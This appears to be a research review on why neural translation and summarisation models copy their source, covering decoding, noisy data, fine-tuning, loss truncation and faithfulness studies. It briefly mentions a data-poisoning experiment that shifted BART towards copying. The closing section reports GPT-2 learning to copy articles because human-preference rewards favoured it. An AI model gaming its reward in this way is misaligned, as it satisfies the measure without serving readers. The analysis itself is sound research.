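The formula describes a search over every possible output, but practical decoders build the output one word at a time. Ott and colleagues measured the probability that the English–French model assigned to each word of a copied sentence. The first word had a very low probability, which matched the share of copies in the training data. After about three copied words, the model was almost certain to continue copying.

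Take an invented 20-word sentence. Suppose each word of the best translation has a probability of 0.75, while the first word of the copy has a probability of 0.01 and every later one 0.99. The probabilities of the two complete outputs are

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 0.008$$

The complete copy is more than twice as likely as the complete translation, but it is less likely until the 17th word. Greedy decoding would miss it because it would not choose the first copied word. Beam search finds it only if the beam is wide enough to keep the copy until then. A wider beam therefore produces a worse translation here, because it finds the more likely output.

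If this account is right, wide beams should be harmless when the training data is clean. Ott and colleagues found that models trained on a small clean set of English–German pairs improved as the beam widened. Their English–French model, trained on data that included copies, scored 41.6 on 500 test sentences with a beam of five and 33.5 with a beam of 200. Copies explain at least part of this drop, although wide beams may have other drawbacks.

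With greedy decoding, the English–French model still copied 2.6% of the time, even though it should almost never have chosen a first word with a probability of 1% or 2%. That probability is an average, so for certain inputs, such as titles or lists of names, copying may have been the most likely output from the start. The measure also counts partial copies, which can begin after the first word.

Sampling should produce copies about as often as they occur in the training data, however many translations a sentence has. When Ott and colleagues sampled from the models trained with artificial copy noise, this was roughly true once they included partial copies. Exact copies alone were less common than in the training data at low noise levels and more common at high ones. The models had evidently assigned some of the probability of copying to near-copies, which were absent from the training data.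 A model trained with 1% copies could therefore appear almost normal under sampling but perform badly with a wide beam.

Dividing an output's log-probability by its length is a common remedy for decoders that favour short outputs, but it does not help much here. Yoshida and colleagues note that a copy is about as long as a translation, so the correction barely changes their ranking. Ott and colleagues had more success filtering poor pairs out of the training data and discarding finished outputs that shared at least half their words with the source. Both measures largely prevented the decline with wide beams, and together they raised the best BLEU score by 0.5.

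### Later evidence from transformers and language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the controlled test, with a known share of copies, on a transformer or a large language model, but later experiments test parts of the explanation.

Transformers may be less prone to copying than the 2018 models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a transformer from scratch on the English–German data in which Ott and colleagues had looked for copies. With a beam of five, only 20 of its 3,003 test outputs (0.7%) overlapped with the source by more than half. That is below the share of copies in the training data. The comparison with the earlier English–French result is rough because the language pair differs. A second transformer that started from a pretrained model produced 50 such outputs. Copy noise can't explain this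 difference, since both transformers trained on the same sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, in which the model had learned to reproduce most of its input.

The interaction with beam search persisted after the change of architecture. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested a large transformer on 12 translation directions for which it had seen no direct examples. Its output stayed in the source language 6.8% of the time with a beam of five and 10.0% with a beam of 20. From French to German, the rates were 29.4% and 45.5%, and most of these outputs were close copies. The cause of the copying is less clear than in 2018, because Yang and colleagues did not add or remove copies in the training data. But they describe the same pattern in the probabilities, in which the first word in the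 wrong language is penalised heavily and later ones only slightly.

An exact search shows more directly which output is most likely under a model. Yoshida and colleagues ran one on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for 1,000 written requests. The most likely response was empty for 71% of them, and the others often repeated the request. Most of the requests with a non-empty response asked for a fact with only one correct answer. This fits the idea that a single bad output becomes the most likely one when there are many good answers, though nobody knows what share of LLaMA's training data was empty or repeated text.

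Fine-tuning experiments also support the distinction between consistent and random faults. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced 20–40% of the French targets in an English–French dataset with unrelated sentences. Llama-2 7B lost at most 2.0 BLEU points from a clean score of 52.0, and the smaller Qwen2 lost at most 2.4 from 44.8. GPT-2 lost most of its score, but it could barely translate even before the noise was added. The larger models' results resemble the 2018 results for mismatched sentences. The training method, a form of LoRA, may also have contributed to them.

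Consistent faults had a much stronger effect in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2 7B on 1,024 English–German pairs whose German side was a crude word-by-word translation. The model then translated word by word in other language pairs, including Chinese to English. The same fault on the source side did much less harm. In a separate test, the model was trained only to translate into English and then asked to translate out of it. Quality fell sharply, and Zhu and colleagues report that the outputs often just repeated the source sentence. None of the training targets were deliberate copies, but the model had apparently learned to answer in English, which it could do by repeating the English source.

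## Copying learned early in ordinary fine-tuning

Summarisation models can copy more than their training examples do even when nobody has tampered with the data. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tracked this copying during ordinary fine-tuning. They trained BART-Large and PEGASUS-Large on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and the interviews by the US radio network NPR in MediaSum, a collection of broadcast interviews with summaries.

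They saved each model at ten points, the last at the end of training, and used each version to summarise 800 articles held back from training. They then measured n-gram overlap, the share of a summary's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the source. This is 100% minus the novel n-gram rate, so unlike the sentence-similarity score it counts only exact matches. The target was the overlap between the reference summaries and their articles.

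### From heavy copying towards the references

On all three datasets, both models copied heavily at the start and less as training went on. On XSum, BART came close to the target after 10% of its training and PEGASUS after about 30%. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's overlap levelled off after 30% and PEGASUS's after 60%, both well above the references. Neither model reached the target on MediaSum, although BART's overlap was still falling at the end.

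BART and PEGASUS already tend to copy when fine-tuning begins, as Goyal and colleagues point out, and in these runs fine-tuning mostly taught the models to copy less. The results therefore don't quite show what Goyal and colleagues conclude, that models learn to copy early in fine-tuning.

The checkpoints are also too far apart to show the earliest changes. BART was near its XSum target at the first checkpoint, after 2,000 steps of 16 examples each. For comparison, one pass through the 2,000 training examples in the 2024 poisoning experiment would take 125 steps of that size.

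Changes in copying did not correspond to changes in quality. BART's ROUGE score on XSum rose from 41.9 at the first checkpoint to 44.7 at the end, while its overlap barely changed. On MediaSum, its overlap kept falling without a matching gain in ROUGE.

Goyal and colleagues used an automatic classifier to estimate the share of summary sentences that contained a factual error, and found it roughly proportional to how abstractive the summaries were. When the overlap between BART's summaries and the CNN/DailyMail articles dropped suddenly at 30% of training, its error rate rose. On XSum, errors kept increasing after the overlap had settled, probably because many of the reference summaries contain details that the article doesn't support. In one example, BART became confident about the correct words early, but began to predict the unsupported ones only after about 40% of training.

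Other researchers have found a similar shortfall in abstraction. *FEQA* (2020) compared several summarisation models and found that the training data influenced abstractiveness more than the choice of model did. All the models were less abstractive than the reference summaries, even on XSum. *BRIO* (2022) trained a model to give better candidate summaries higher probabilities. This model was more abstractive than BART but still used fewer new phrases than the references.

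### Better probabilities, same output

To find out why models stopped short of the target, Goyal and colleagues ranked 1,000 random training examples by the share of the summary's word pairs that also occur in the article. They then tracked the probability that BART gave to the reference summaries in the top and bottom quarters. The high-overlap quarter had slightly higher probabilities on XSum and much higher ones on CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, although the low-overlap quarter's probabilities also rose steadily on those two datasets.

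This improvement may not change what the model writes. Suppose that at some point in a summary, the word that continues a copied sentence has a probability of 0.80 early in training, and the word that begins a good paraphrase has 0.10. Later in training, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.35. The loss on the paraphrase word has fallen from 2.3 to 1.0, but greedy decoding still picks the copied word and will do so until the paraphrase word becomes more probable. Sampling would show the improvement sooner, because the model would choose the paraphrase word 35% of the time instead of 10%.

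The argument assumes greedy decoding, but the summaries in the experiment came from beam search with five or six beams. The conclusion probably still holds, since beam search should favour copied sentences at least as strongly as greedy decoding does.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the gap as overfitting to the easier, more extractive examples, but it may have arisen without overfitting. A high-overlap reference is easier for any model to predict because the article supplies most of its words. As in machine translation, a copy may also be the most likely output because the model divides the probability of paraphrasing among many wordings.

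A model that had learned the right proportions could therefore still copy more than its references do. Sampling summaries from the saved checkpoints would help to separate the two explanations. If the sampled summaries overlapped with the source texts as much as the references do, the decoding method would be causing the excess copying, and longer or better training would do little to remove it.

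The contrast with XSum is also weaker evidence than it looks. XSum's references are much more abstractive, so even its high-overlap quarter probably contains less copying than the same quarter of CNN/DailyMail. The gap between XSum's quarters should therefore be smaller, whatever the model had learned.

### A paraphrasing model that turned to copying

In the most relevant experiment, Goyal and colleagues started instead with a version of BART already fine-tuned on XSum. Without further training, it wrote highly abstractive summaries of CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum articles. They then fine-tuned it on each of these datasets to see whether it would keep paraphrasing.

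Training first on XSum brought no lasting benefit. The model became extractive after a small number of steps, and from then on its overlap closely followed that of a model that started from plain BART.

This is much better evidence than the main experiment that models learn to copy early. The XSum model wasn't copying when the new training began, so its copying can't simply be left over from the start. It learned to copy from ordinary training on CNN/DailyMail, without anyone adding copied summaries to the data. Some of the dataset's reference summaries are lifted closely from the article, and others use new wording.

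The references in the new datasets are more extractive than the summaries the XSum model was writing, so a model that learned to imitate them had to copy more. But the model ended up copying even more than the references do, and the data does not explain this excess.

Fine-tuning seems able to quickly increase or decrease how much a model copies, so a fast shift towards copying doesn't show that models are especially prone to it. Plain BART shifted just as decisively away from copying when it trained on XSum, going from heavy copying to nearly the right amount within the first tenth of training. When it learned to copy, however, it overshot the right amount.

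A fine-tuned model that copies may still be able to paraphrase. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) studied token induction heads, parts of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what came next. Disabling 32 of these heads made three models paraphrase a passage they would otherwise have copied. These were general language models rather than fine-tuned summarisers, but the result suggests that one network can have both abilities, and that small internal changes can determine which one it uses. Fine-tuning BART on CNN/DailyMail may have made such a change.

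Summary length is a possible confounder. XSum summaries are one sentence long, while those in the other two datasets have several. A model trained to write one sentence might fill the extra length with copied sentences, even if the new references were as abstractive as the old ones. Fine-tuning the XSum model on longer but equally abstractive summaries would test this. The experiment also used only BART, and Goyal and colleagues don't say exactly how many steps the change took.

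Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, also fine-tuned the XSum version of BART on CNN/DailyMail, but they measured unsupported names, dates and numbers instead of copying. They found that 68% of the model's summaries contained at least one, which is hard to reconcile with a model that mostly copies. The paper defines an unsupported item in one place as one missing from the reference summary, and in another as one missing from the source. The first definition may explain the discrepancy, because it could count a detail copied accurately from the source as an error.

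### Training only on the harder tokens

If a model learns mostly from easy, copied tokens, ignoring those tokens for part of training should make its summaries more abstractive. Goyal and colleagues tested this by adapting a method called loss truncation.

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) originally designed the method to stop models from inventing facts. After a period of normal training, they dropped the examples with the highest losses. Of 300 news headlines they checked by hand, 35% contained facts missing from the article. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the rest.

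Goyal and colleagues applied the idea to single tokens and, for abstractiveness, reversed it:

1. Fine-tune the model normally for 3,000 steps.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the most recent 10,000 tokens, and use it to set a threshold *q* at a chosen percentile *p*. They set *p* to 20.
3. After step 3,000, calculate every token's loss as usual, but replace it with zero if it is below *q*.
4. Update the model using the remaining losses, and continue to step 8,000.

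The loss for one summary then becomes

$$\ell' = \sum_t m_t\,\ell_t \qquad\text{where } m_t = 1 \text{ if } \ell_t > q \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

An ignored token still forms part of the context for the tokens after it, but the model gets no credit for predicting it.

An invented reference summary for the bridge passage is "Cracks have shut Mill Street bridge to lorries until autumn". We assume that each word is one token with one loss, and that these ten losses are the only ones recorded.

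| Token | Probability | Loss | Used if the lowest 20% are ignored | Used if only the highest 20% count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 0.05 | 3.00 | Yes | Yes |
| have | 0.30 | 1.20 | Yes | No |
| shut | 0.10 | 2.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Mill | 0.60 | 0.51 | Yes | No |
| Street | 0.99 | 0.01 | No | No |
| bridge | 0.98 | 0.02 | No | No |
| to | 0.90 | 0.11 | Yes | No |
| lorries | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
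| until | 0.20 | 1.61 | Yes | No |
| autumn | 0.40 | 0.92 | Yes | No |

The last two columns differ because the description of the method is ambiguous. A threshold at the 20th percentile would normally mean ignoring the lowest fifth of the losses. But in a 2021 draft, Goyal and colleagues describe the top *p* per cent as the high-loss tokens, which would mean ignoring the lowest four fifths.

The two readings affect training very differently. Under the first, the method ignores "Street" and "bridge", which the model already predicts almost perfectly. Together they contribute only 0.03 to a total loss of 9.73, so ignoring them barely changes the update. Under the second, training continues only on "Cracks" and "shut", the two words that depart most clearly from the expected wording. This would make a strong effect on copying much easier to explain. Anyone repeating the experiment should probably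 try both readings.

A low loss is only a rough sign of unwanted copying. In the example, "Street" is easy to predict because it completes a name that any good summary would copy.

With every version of truncation, overlap dropped sharply once truncation began at step 3,000 and kept falling. On both CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, it came close to the references' level, which neither the plain model nor the one from XSum had done.

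The effect on quality is less clear, because the 2021 draft gives no ROUGE scores or error rates for the more abstractive models. It does include two of their summaries, one of them about a ferry that sank off Myanmar. The ordinary model's summary of that story consists entirely of three copied spans, including "Fatal ferry disasters are nothing new to the region", and has a density of about 12. The summary from the model trained with truncation covers much the same facts with a density of about 1.9.

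The other summary contains a serious error. The article reports that NATO jets intercepted Russian military aircraft as they neared Latvian airspace. The ordinary model copies this almost word for word. The more abstractive model writes that the Russian planes "flew into Latvian airspace", which the article doesn't report and which would violate a NATO member's territory. It also describes the flights as part of Russia's preparations for military exercises, although the article says only that the two coincided. Two examples can't establish an error rate, but this is the kind of mistake we would expect if errors rise with abstraction. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that users adjust *p* to choose their own balance.

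They also reversed the truncation on XSum, ignoring high-loss tokens after 5,000 steps. This reduced factual errors and left ROUGE and abstractiveness about the same. Dropping whole summaries, as Kang and Hashimoto had done, did not help, perhaps because three or four wrong words have little effect on the average loss of a 20-word summary. Flores and Cohan had slightly more success dropping whole summaries, which reduced the share of XSum outputs with unsupported details from 76.9% to 72.6%. They found that references with and without such details had very similar losses, which makes the bad ones hard to filter out by loss.

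### Fine-tuned large language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-checkpoint measurement on a large language model fine-tuned to summarise. The available evidence suggests that such a model would begin fine-tuning with a different tendency to copy than BART and PEGASUS had.

In *Not too long do read* (2025), Lyu and Ke gave five open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, a handful of examples and asked them to summarise about 35,600 scientific abstracts. Without fine-tuning, between 88% and 93% of the three-word sequences in their summaries were new, compared with 95% in summaries by researchers. Sampling may have made the outputs more varied, but these models clearly paraphrase by default. *SAUCE* (2026), which tested summaries of translated conversations, found that some models paraphrase more than others. Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep the source's wording, while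 GPT-4o replaced specific statements with more general ones.

A prompted model may also keep the same style across datasets. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3's summaries were about equally abstractive for CNN and BBC articles. On the BBC articles, two models trained on summarisation were more abstractive than GPT-3.

The closest comparison for a modern language model is therefore the version of BART that had already learned to paraphrase. If the modern model behaves the same way, fine-tuning it on partly extractive summaries would make it copy more, possibly very quickly. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that about 1,000 examples can be enough to align a language model with the style and format users want, and that most of the change is in stylistic tokens. That evidence concerns general instruction-following,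 so it makes a fast shift in summarisation plausible but does not show that one occurs.

Results from an earlier stage of training support the idea that copying comes before harder skills. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on nine languages, saving it 200 times during training. They regularly asked it to translate single words. After the model had processed between 7 and 15 billion tokens, copying rose to 56% of outputs, with the model repeating either the word itself or an example in the prompt. The model first translated words that shared no tokens across the two languages at around 11 billion tokens, and incorrect copying then declined for the rest of training.

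Models can also learn to copy first when they are trained without reference summaries. *The Summary Loop* (2021) trained GPT-2, a small decoder-only model, using scores for fluency and for how much of the article's content a summary covered. In the first two days of the ten-day training run, the model learned to copy from the article, which earned high scores on both.

Extractive training material doesn't always make a model more extractive. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual version of T5, partly on artificial data derived from extractive summaries. The model's summaries were less novel than the human references, but generally no less novel than those of models trained on their own earlier output.

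Some newer fine-tuning methods could preserve a language model's tendency to paraphrase. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) describes a method that ignores the tokens to which an existing instruction-tuned model gives the lowest probability, so that fine-tuning on one task does less damage to performance on others. This is the opposite of the truncation that made BART more abstractive. But if a model already paraphrases, the low-probability tokens might include the first words of copied sentences, and ignoring those would make the model less likely to learn to copy.

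## Training sets sorted by how much their summaries copy

Models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail copy far more than models fine-tuned on XSum, but the two datasets differ in more than how much their summaries copy. A cleaner test is to sort one dataset's examples by how much their summaries copy and train a separate model on each part. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) did this in *Faithful or Extractive?* to find out how much faithfulness a summariser can gain just by copying more.

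### Four levels of copying in one dataset

The researchers used two datasets. Gigaword has about 3.8 million examples, each pairing the first sentence of a news article with the article's headline. WikiHow has about a million examples, each pairing a paragraph of instructions with a one-sentence summary. The researchers rejected CNN/DailyMail because its reference summaries copy too much, and XSum because almost 77% of its reference summaries contain details that the article doesn't support.

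The experiment had four steps:

1. Calculate the coverage of every reference summary, the share of its words that come from the source.
2. Divide the examples into four groups of roughly equal size, from lowest coverage to highest.
3. Fine-tune one copy of BART on each group, without doing anything else to improve faithfulness, and a fifth copy (the baseline) on all the data.
4. Summarise 200 articles with each model, and ask three people per summary whether the article supports it. The faithfulness score is the percentage of "yes" answers.

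| Training data | Gigaword: coverage | Gigaword: faithfulness | WikiHow: coverage | WikiHow: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-coverage quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 81.3% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 87.6% |
| Highest-coverage quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| All data (baseline) | 76.1% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 88.3% |

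Ladhak and colleagues print the two WikiHow columns the other way round. This is almost certainly a mistake, because only the order above agrees with their other figures and their conclusions.

Models trained on summaries that copy more also copy more themselves, and their summaries are more faithful. But coverage mostly measures shared vocabulary, so the experiment is weaker evidence about copied sentences. One summary from the highest-coverage WikiHow model reads "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work." Every word occurs in the article, but the longest run it shares with the printed part of the article is "contractors and freelancers".

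The baselines copied more than the four models did on average. Weighted by training set size, the four models' average coverage is 67% on Gigaword and 78% on WikiHow, while the baselines reached 76% and 82.5%. So a model trained on a mixture of copying and paraphrasing seems to lean towards copying, as BART did on CNN/DailyMail. One possible reason is that, as in machine translation, a source has only one exact copy but many good rewordings. The four models' smaller training sets are unlikely to explain the difference on Gigaword, where each quarter still had over 900,000 examples.

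### Faithfulness at an equal level of copying

Ladhak and colleagues used the four models as controls. The models' curve of faithfulness against coverage shows how faithful BART becomes when it simply copies more. A method that makes summaries more faithful in some other way should lie above this curve.

If a system has coverage *c*, and the nearest controls on either side have coverage *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> and faithfulness *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, a straight line between them gives the expected faithfulness:

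$$f^*(c) = f_1 + \frac{c-c_1}{c_2-c_1}\,(f_2-f_1)$$

They tested two existing methods. One was Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation. The other, DAE, trains only on the words of each reference that an automatic checker considers supported. On Gigaword, loss truncation had a coverage of 79.6%, where the line gives a faithfulness of 87.8%. Its actual score was 87.2%, so it fell 0.6 points short. The same calculation for the other systems gives these results:

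| System | Gigaword: faithfulness | Distance from the line | WikiHow: faithfulness | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3% | −3.8 | 86.9% | −1.2 |
| Loss truncation | 87.2% | −0.6 | 87.8% | −0.9 |
| DAE | 86.3% | −1.2 | 88.8% | +0.3 |
| Selector | 84.2% | +2.5 | 87.8% | +1.2 |

(The WikiHow baseline scores 86.9% here and 88.3% in the earlier table because the paper gives both figures. With the higher one, it would lie almost exactly on the line.)

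Neither existing method consistently beat a control that copied as much. Ladhak and colleagues go further and conclude that the methods' gains come mainly from extra copying, but their Gigaword figures don't support this. Loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points and faithfulness by 3.8 points, but along the line, that much extra coverage corresponds to a faithfulness gain of only 0.6 points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, such as dropping bad training examples.

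Many of these distances could also be due to chance. With 200 summaries per system, a faithfulness score near 87% has a standard error of 1.4 to 2.4 points, depending on how often the three raters agree. Only the Gigaword baseline's shortfall and perhaps the selector's lead are large enough to take seriously.

The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own system. It scores the four controls' summaries of an article with a classifier trained on the human judgements, then picks the most abstractive one that the classifier rates as faithful. On Gigaword its coverage was 64.6%, well below the baseline's 76.1%, and its faithfulness was slightly higher. When they chose summaries using the human judgements directly, faithfulness reached 98% at a coverage of 63.6%. That figure is an upper bound, because they used the same judgements to choose the summaries and to score them. It still shows that for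 nearly every article at least one of the four controls wrote a faithful summary, so BART's errors are not an unavoidable result of paraphrasing.

### Whether copying itself makes the difference

The four quarters differ in more than copying. An invented name in a reference lowers its coverage just as a good paraphrase does, so the lowest-coverage quarter probably contains the most unsupported references. Kang and Hashimoto found many unsupported headlines, so this effect could be large. The model trained on that quarter may have learned to invent things as well as to paraphrase. On WikiHow, the highest-coverage quarter also has much longer source texts than the lowest (92 words against 51) and shorter summaries (5.5 words against 7.6), which have fewer words to get wrong. On Gigaword the lengths are nearly equal, so its results are easier to interpret.

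Experiments that change only the decoding of a finished model avoid these problems. They are better evidence that copying itself reduces errors, since the model's training stays the same. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues gradually forced models to write more abstractively and had people check the results. Factual accuracy generally fell, though at different rates. *BLooP* (2026) describes a decoding method that does the opposite by steering a language model towards two-word sequences from the source. Llama's summaries became more faithful and less abstractive, and human raters found them no harder to read.

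However, a better model can evidently paraphrase more and still make fewer mistakes. In *FEQA*, people judged whether sentences from several models trained on CNN/DailyMail were faithful to the source. The sentences excluded exact copies of all or part of a source sentence. People judged 95% of the sentences from BERTSUM, which builds on a pretrained language model, to be faithful, compared with 70% from the pointer-generator network. BERTSUM also paraphrased more, with 39% new three-word sequences compared with 13%.

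### Data, architecture and habits that carry over

*FEQA* also allows a direct comparison of the training data and the model design as causes of copying, because two of its models trained on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The figures are the shares of three-word sequences that were new:

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 7.4% | 91.3% |
| BERTSUM | 23.1% | 91.4% |
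| Human references | 71.2% | 96.1% |

Switching the dataset changed the rate by 68 to 84 points. Switching the model changed it by 16 points on CNN/DailyMail and hardly at all on XSum, even though only the pointer-generator network has a dedicated copying mechanism.

The models trained on CNN/DailyMail also copied far more than their reference summaries did. Between 62% and 89% of the models' sentences copied all or part of a single source sentence, or shortened one by deleting words. According to the paper's table, only 13% of the reference sentences did the same. According to its text, almost half of them were made by word deletion alone, so the gap may be smaller than in the table.

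A model keeps the style of its fine-tuning data when it summarises other documents. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang and colleagues used coverage and density to compare models with human summaries on 12 datasets. All the models were less abstractive than the human-written references, but those fine-tuned on XSum or on informal Reddit stories could write more abstractively than the human summaries in other datasets. Further fine-tuning can quickly change this style. The XSum version of BART started to copy soon after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail began.

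A model may need very few examples to learn such a habit. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS on small samples of XSum. With no examples, its ROUGE-1 score was 19.3, not far above the score for copying an article's first three sentences. Ten examples barely changed the score, but 100 raised it to 39.1, and another 9,900 added less than six points. ROUGE doesn't measure copying, but on XSum a jump this large probably means that the model had stopped reproducing sentences and started to write in the BBC's style. It is therefore plausible that 150 poisoned examples were enough to shift BART in the 2024 poisoning experiment, although they were mixed with 1,850 others, whereas all 100 XSum examples had the same style.

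Extra training on a model's own summaries can also increase copying. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned summarisers on hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers, then added a step called calibration. In the version aimed at relevance, two fine-tuned models wrote several candidate summaries of each text. A program ranked the candidates by similarity to the reference summary, and the training step taught the model to give higher-ranked candidates higher probabilities.

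| | Density of references | Density after fine-tuning | Density after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Chemistry papers | 3.5 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Biomedical papers | 5.9 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The fine-tuned models already copied longer runs of text than the references did, and calibration widened the gap. Calibration was not meant to reward copying, but Adams and colleagues attribute the increase to the candidates, which were highly extractive. Since density also depends on summary length, some of the rise in density could come from longer summaries.

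### What readers gain and lose

The clearest benefit of copying is fewer invented facts, since a sentence copied in full can't contain a wrong name unless the source does. But accurate sentences can still mislead when put together. If a summary of the bridge passage began with "In March, engineers had found cracks in two of its supports", readers wouldn't know what "its" referred to.

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) covers 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 systems that copy whole sentences or parts of them. Two people checked each summary, and found at least one of five faithfulness problems in 30.3% of the summaries.

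| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar word has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A linking word such as "but" lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |
| A pronoun or similar word points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Two passages seem connected in a way they were not | 1.1% |

One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to clean it up. One system copied the first and third points but skipped the rubbish, so the team seems to be going because most climbers fail. Another joined fragments so that more than 200 climbers appeared to have died while cleaning up, when they had died trying to climb the mountain.

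Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite two studies that found about 30% and 42% of abstractive CNN/DailyMail summaries to be unfaithful. The 30.3% for extractive summaries is close to the lower figure but uses a much broader definition. Only the last two problems in the table make a summary contradict or go beyond its source, and together they affect at most 5% of summaries. Most of the others confuse readers rather than misinform them. Copying therefore makes summaries considerably less likely to misinform readers, though they still can.

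The risk of misleading readers depends on which sentences a system copies. A baseline that took the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, because these sentences already belong together. Two systems that picked whichever passages gave the best ROUGE score, often from the middle of the article, had the most. A model that copies the opening of a news story should mislead less often than one that copies from all over it. All 16 systems kept the passages in their original order, but the poisoned summary of copied sentences that Thota and Nilizadeh printed did not. Reordering sentences can also put a pronoun or a "but" in the wrong place.

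Automatic checks are poor at finding these errors. Zhang, Wan and Bansal compared five existing measures with the human labels. The best, BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.37, and the other four were below 0.2. Ladhak and colleagues found that three automatic faithfulness scores rise with coverage, so a model that switches to copying will probably look more faithful even when its selection of sentences is misleading.

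Copying also makes models worse at combining material from across the source. In *FEQA*, 15% of the CNN/DailyMail reference sentences join pieces of three or more source sentences, compared with only 1% to 7% of the sentences written by models trained on that dataset. Some of these models joined two sentences at least about as often as the references did, so they mostly had trouble combining three or more.

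More faithful summaries may also be less relevant. Adams and colleagues asked trained chemists to check abstracts that three versions of their model had written for 25 papers. The version that scored highest on automatic measures of faithfulness made 1.9 errors per abstract, compared with 3.2 for the model before calibration, but the chemists ranked that version's abstracts as the least relevant. This is only weak evidence, because the difference in rank was tiny (2.12 against 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 3).

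### How much recent language models copy

Large language models prompted without fine-tuning on summaries generally copy much less than models trained on CNN/DailyMail, but still stay closer to the source than people do. In the summaries of scientific abstracts that Lyu and Ke collected from five open models, between 33% and 40% of single words did not appear in the source, compared with 46% in the researchers' summaries. The gap for two-word sequences was similar.

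Despite copying less, all five models wrote summaries that were harder to read than the researchers' summaries and even the original abstracts, according to seven standard readability formulas. Lyu and Ke suggest that the models rely too much on technical terms. The models also occasionally copied from the five example summaries in the prompt rather than the abstract. Depending on the model, between 4% and 13% of the outputs shared at least one three-word sequence with the examples. Many of these matches are probably stock phrases, but at least one of DeepSeek-R1's summaries consisted entirely of sequences from the examples.

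Whether a model reasons before it answers may also affect how much it copies. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) reports that on two dialogue datasets, reasoning models used more new wording and had lower coverage than other language models. The other models' summaries were closer to the human references. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception, a reasoning model that kept close to its sources' wording in *SAUCE*. Lyu and Ke also found it the least abstractive of their five models, but they had switched its reasoning off.

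*SAUCE* is also an exception to the usual trade-off. GPT-4o paraphrased more than Mistral-7B, yet its summaries were the most accurate of all the models tested. They also covered less detail, which may explain their accuracy, since general statements are harder to get wrong than specific ones. In addition, the source texts had passed through speech recognition and machine translation, and a model that copies from a garbled transcript copies its mistakes.

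These studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since replaced most of them. The studies also used different documents and measures, so their figures don't show whether language models are copying more or less over time.

Fine-tuning a smaller model on a language model's summaries brings some of the copying back. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) trained small models on summaries that language models had written for 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. The small models' summaries had higher coverage and density than those written by humans or by the language models they learned from. They also scored higher on ROUGE-2 than the average of nine language models (20.5 against 17.3) but lower on BLEURT, which measures similarity of meaning (51.7 against 54.5). We would expect this if the small models gained their ROUGE-2 advantage partly by reusing the article's phrases.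 Training on summaries from nine language models instead of one reduced the copying but did not remove it.

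## Human ratings that rewarded copying, 2019

A model can also learn to copy when it has no reference summaries to imitate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on people's choices between summaries. On news articles, almost every sentence the trained model wrote was copied from the article, although nobody had tampered with the data or asked for extractive summaries.

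### Turning choices into a reward

The researchers used CNN/DailyMail and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts summarised by the people who wrote them. Training went in a loop:

1. GPT-2 writes four summaries of a text, and a paid rater picks the best.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each summary a score.
3. GPT-2 writes more summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more probable.
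4. Raters compare summaries from the updated GPT-2, and the researchers retrain the reward model on all the choices so far.

If *x* is the text, *y*<sub>0</sub> to *y*<sub>3</sub> are the summaries and *y*<sub>*b*</sub> is the rater's choice, the reward model *r* has the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

which is low when the chosen summary scores well above the other three. The reasons for the choice don't enter into it.

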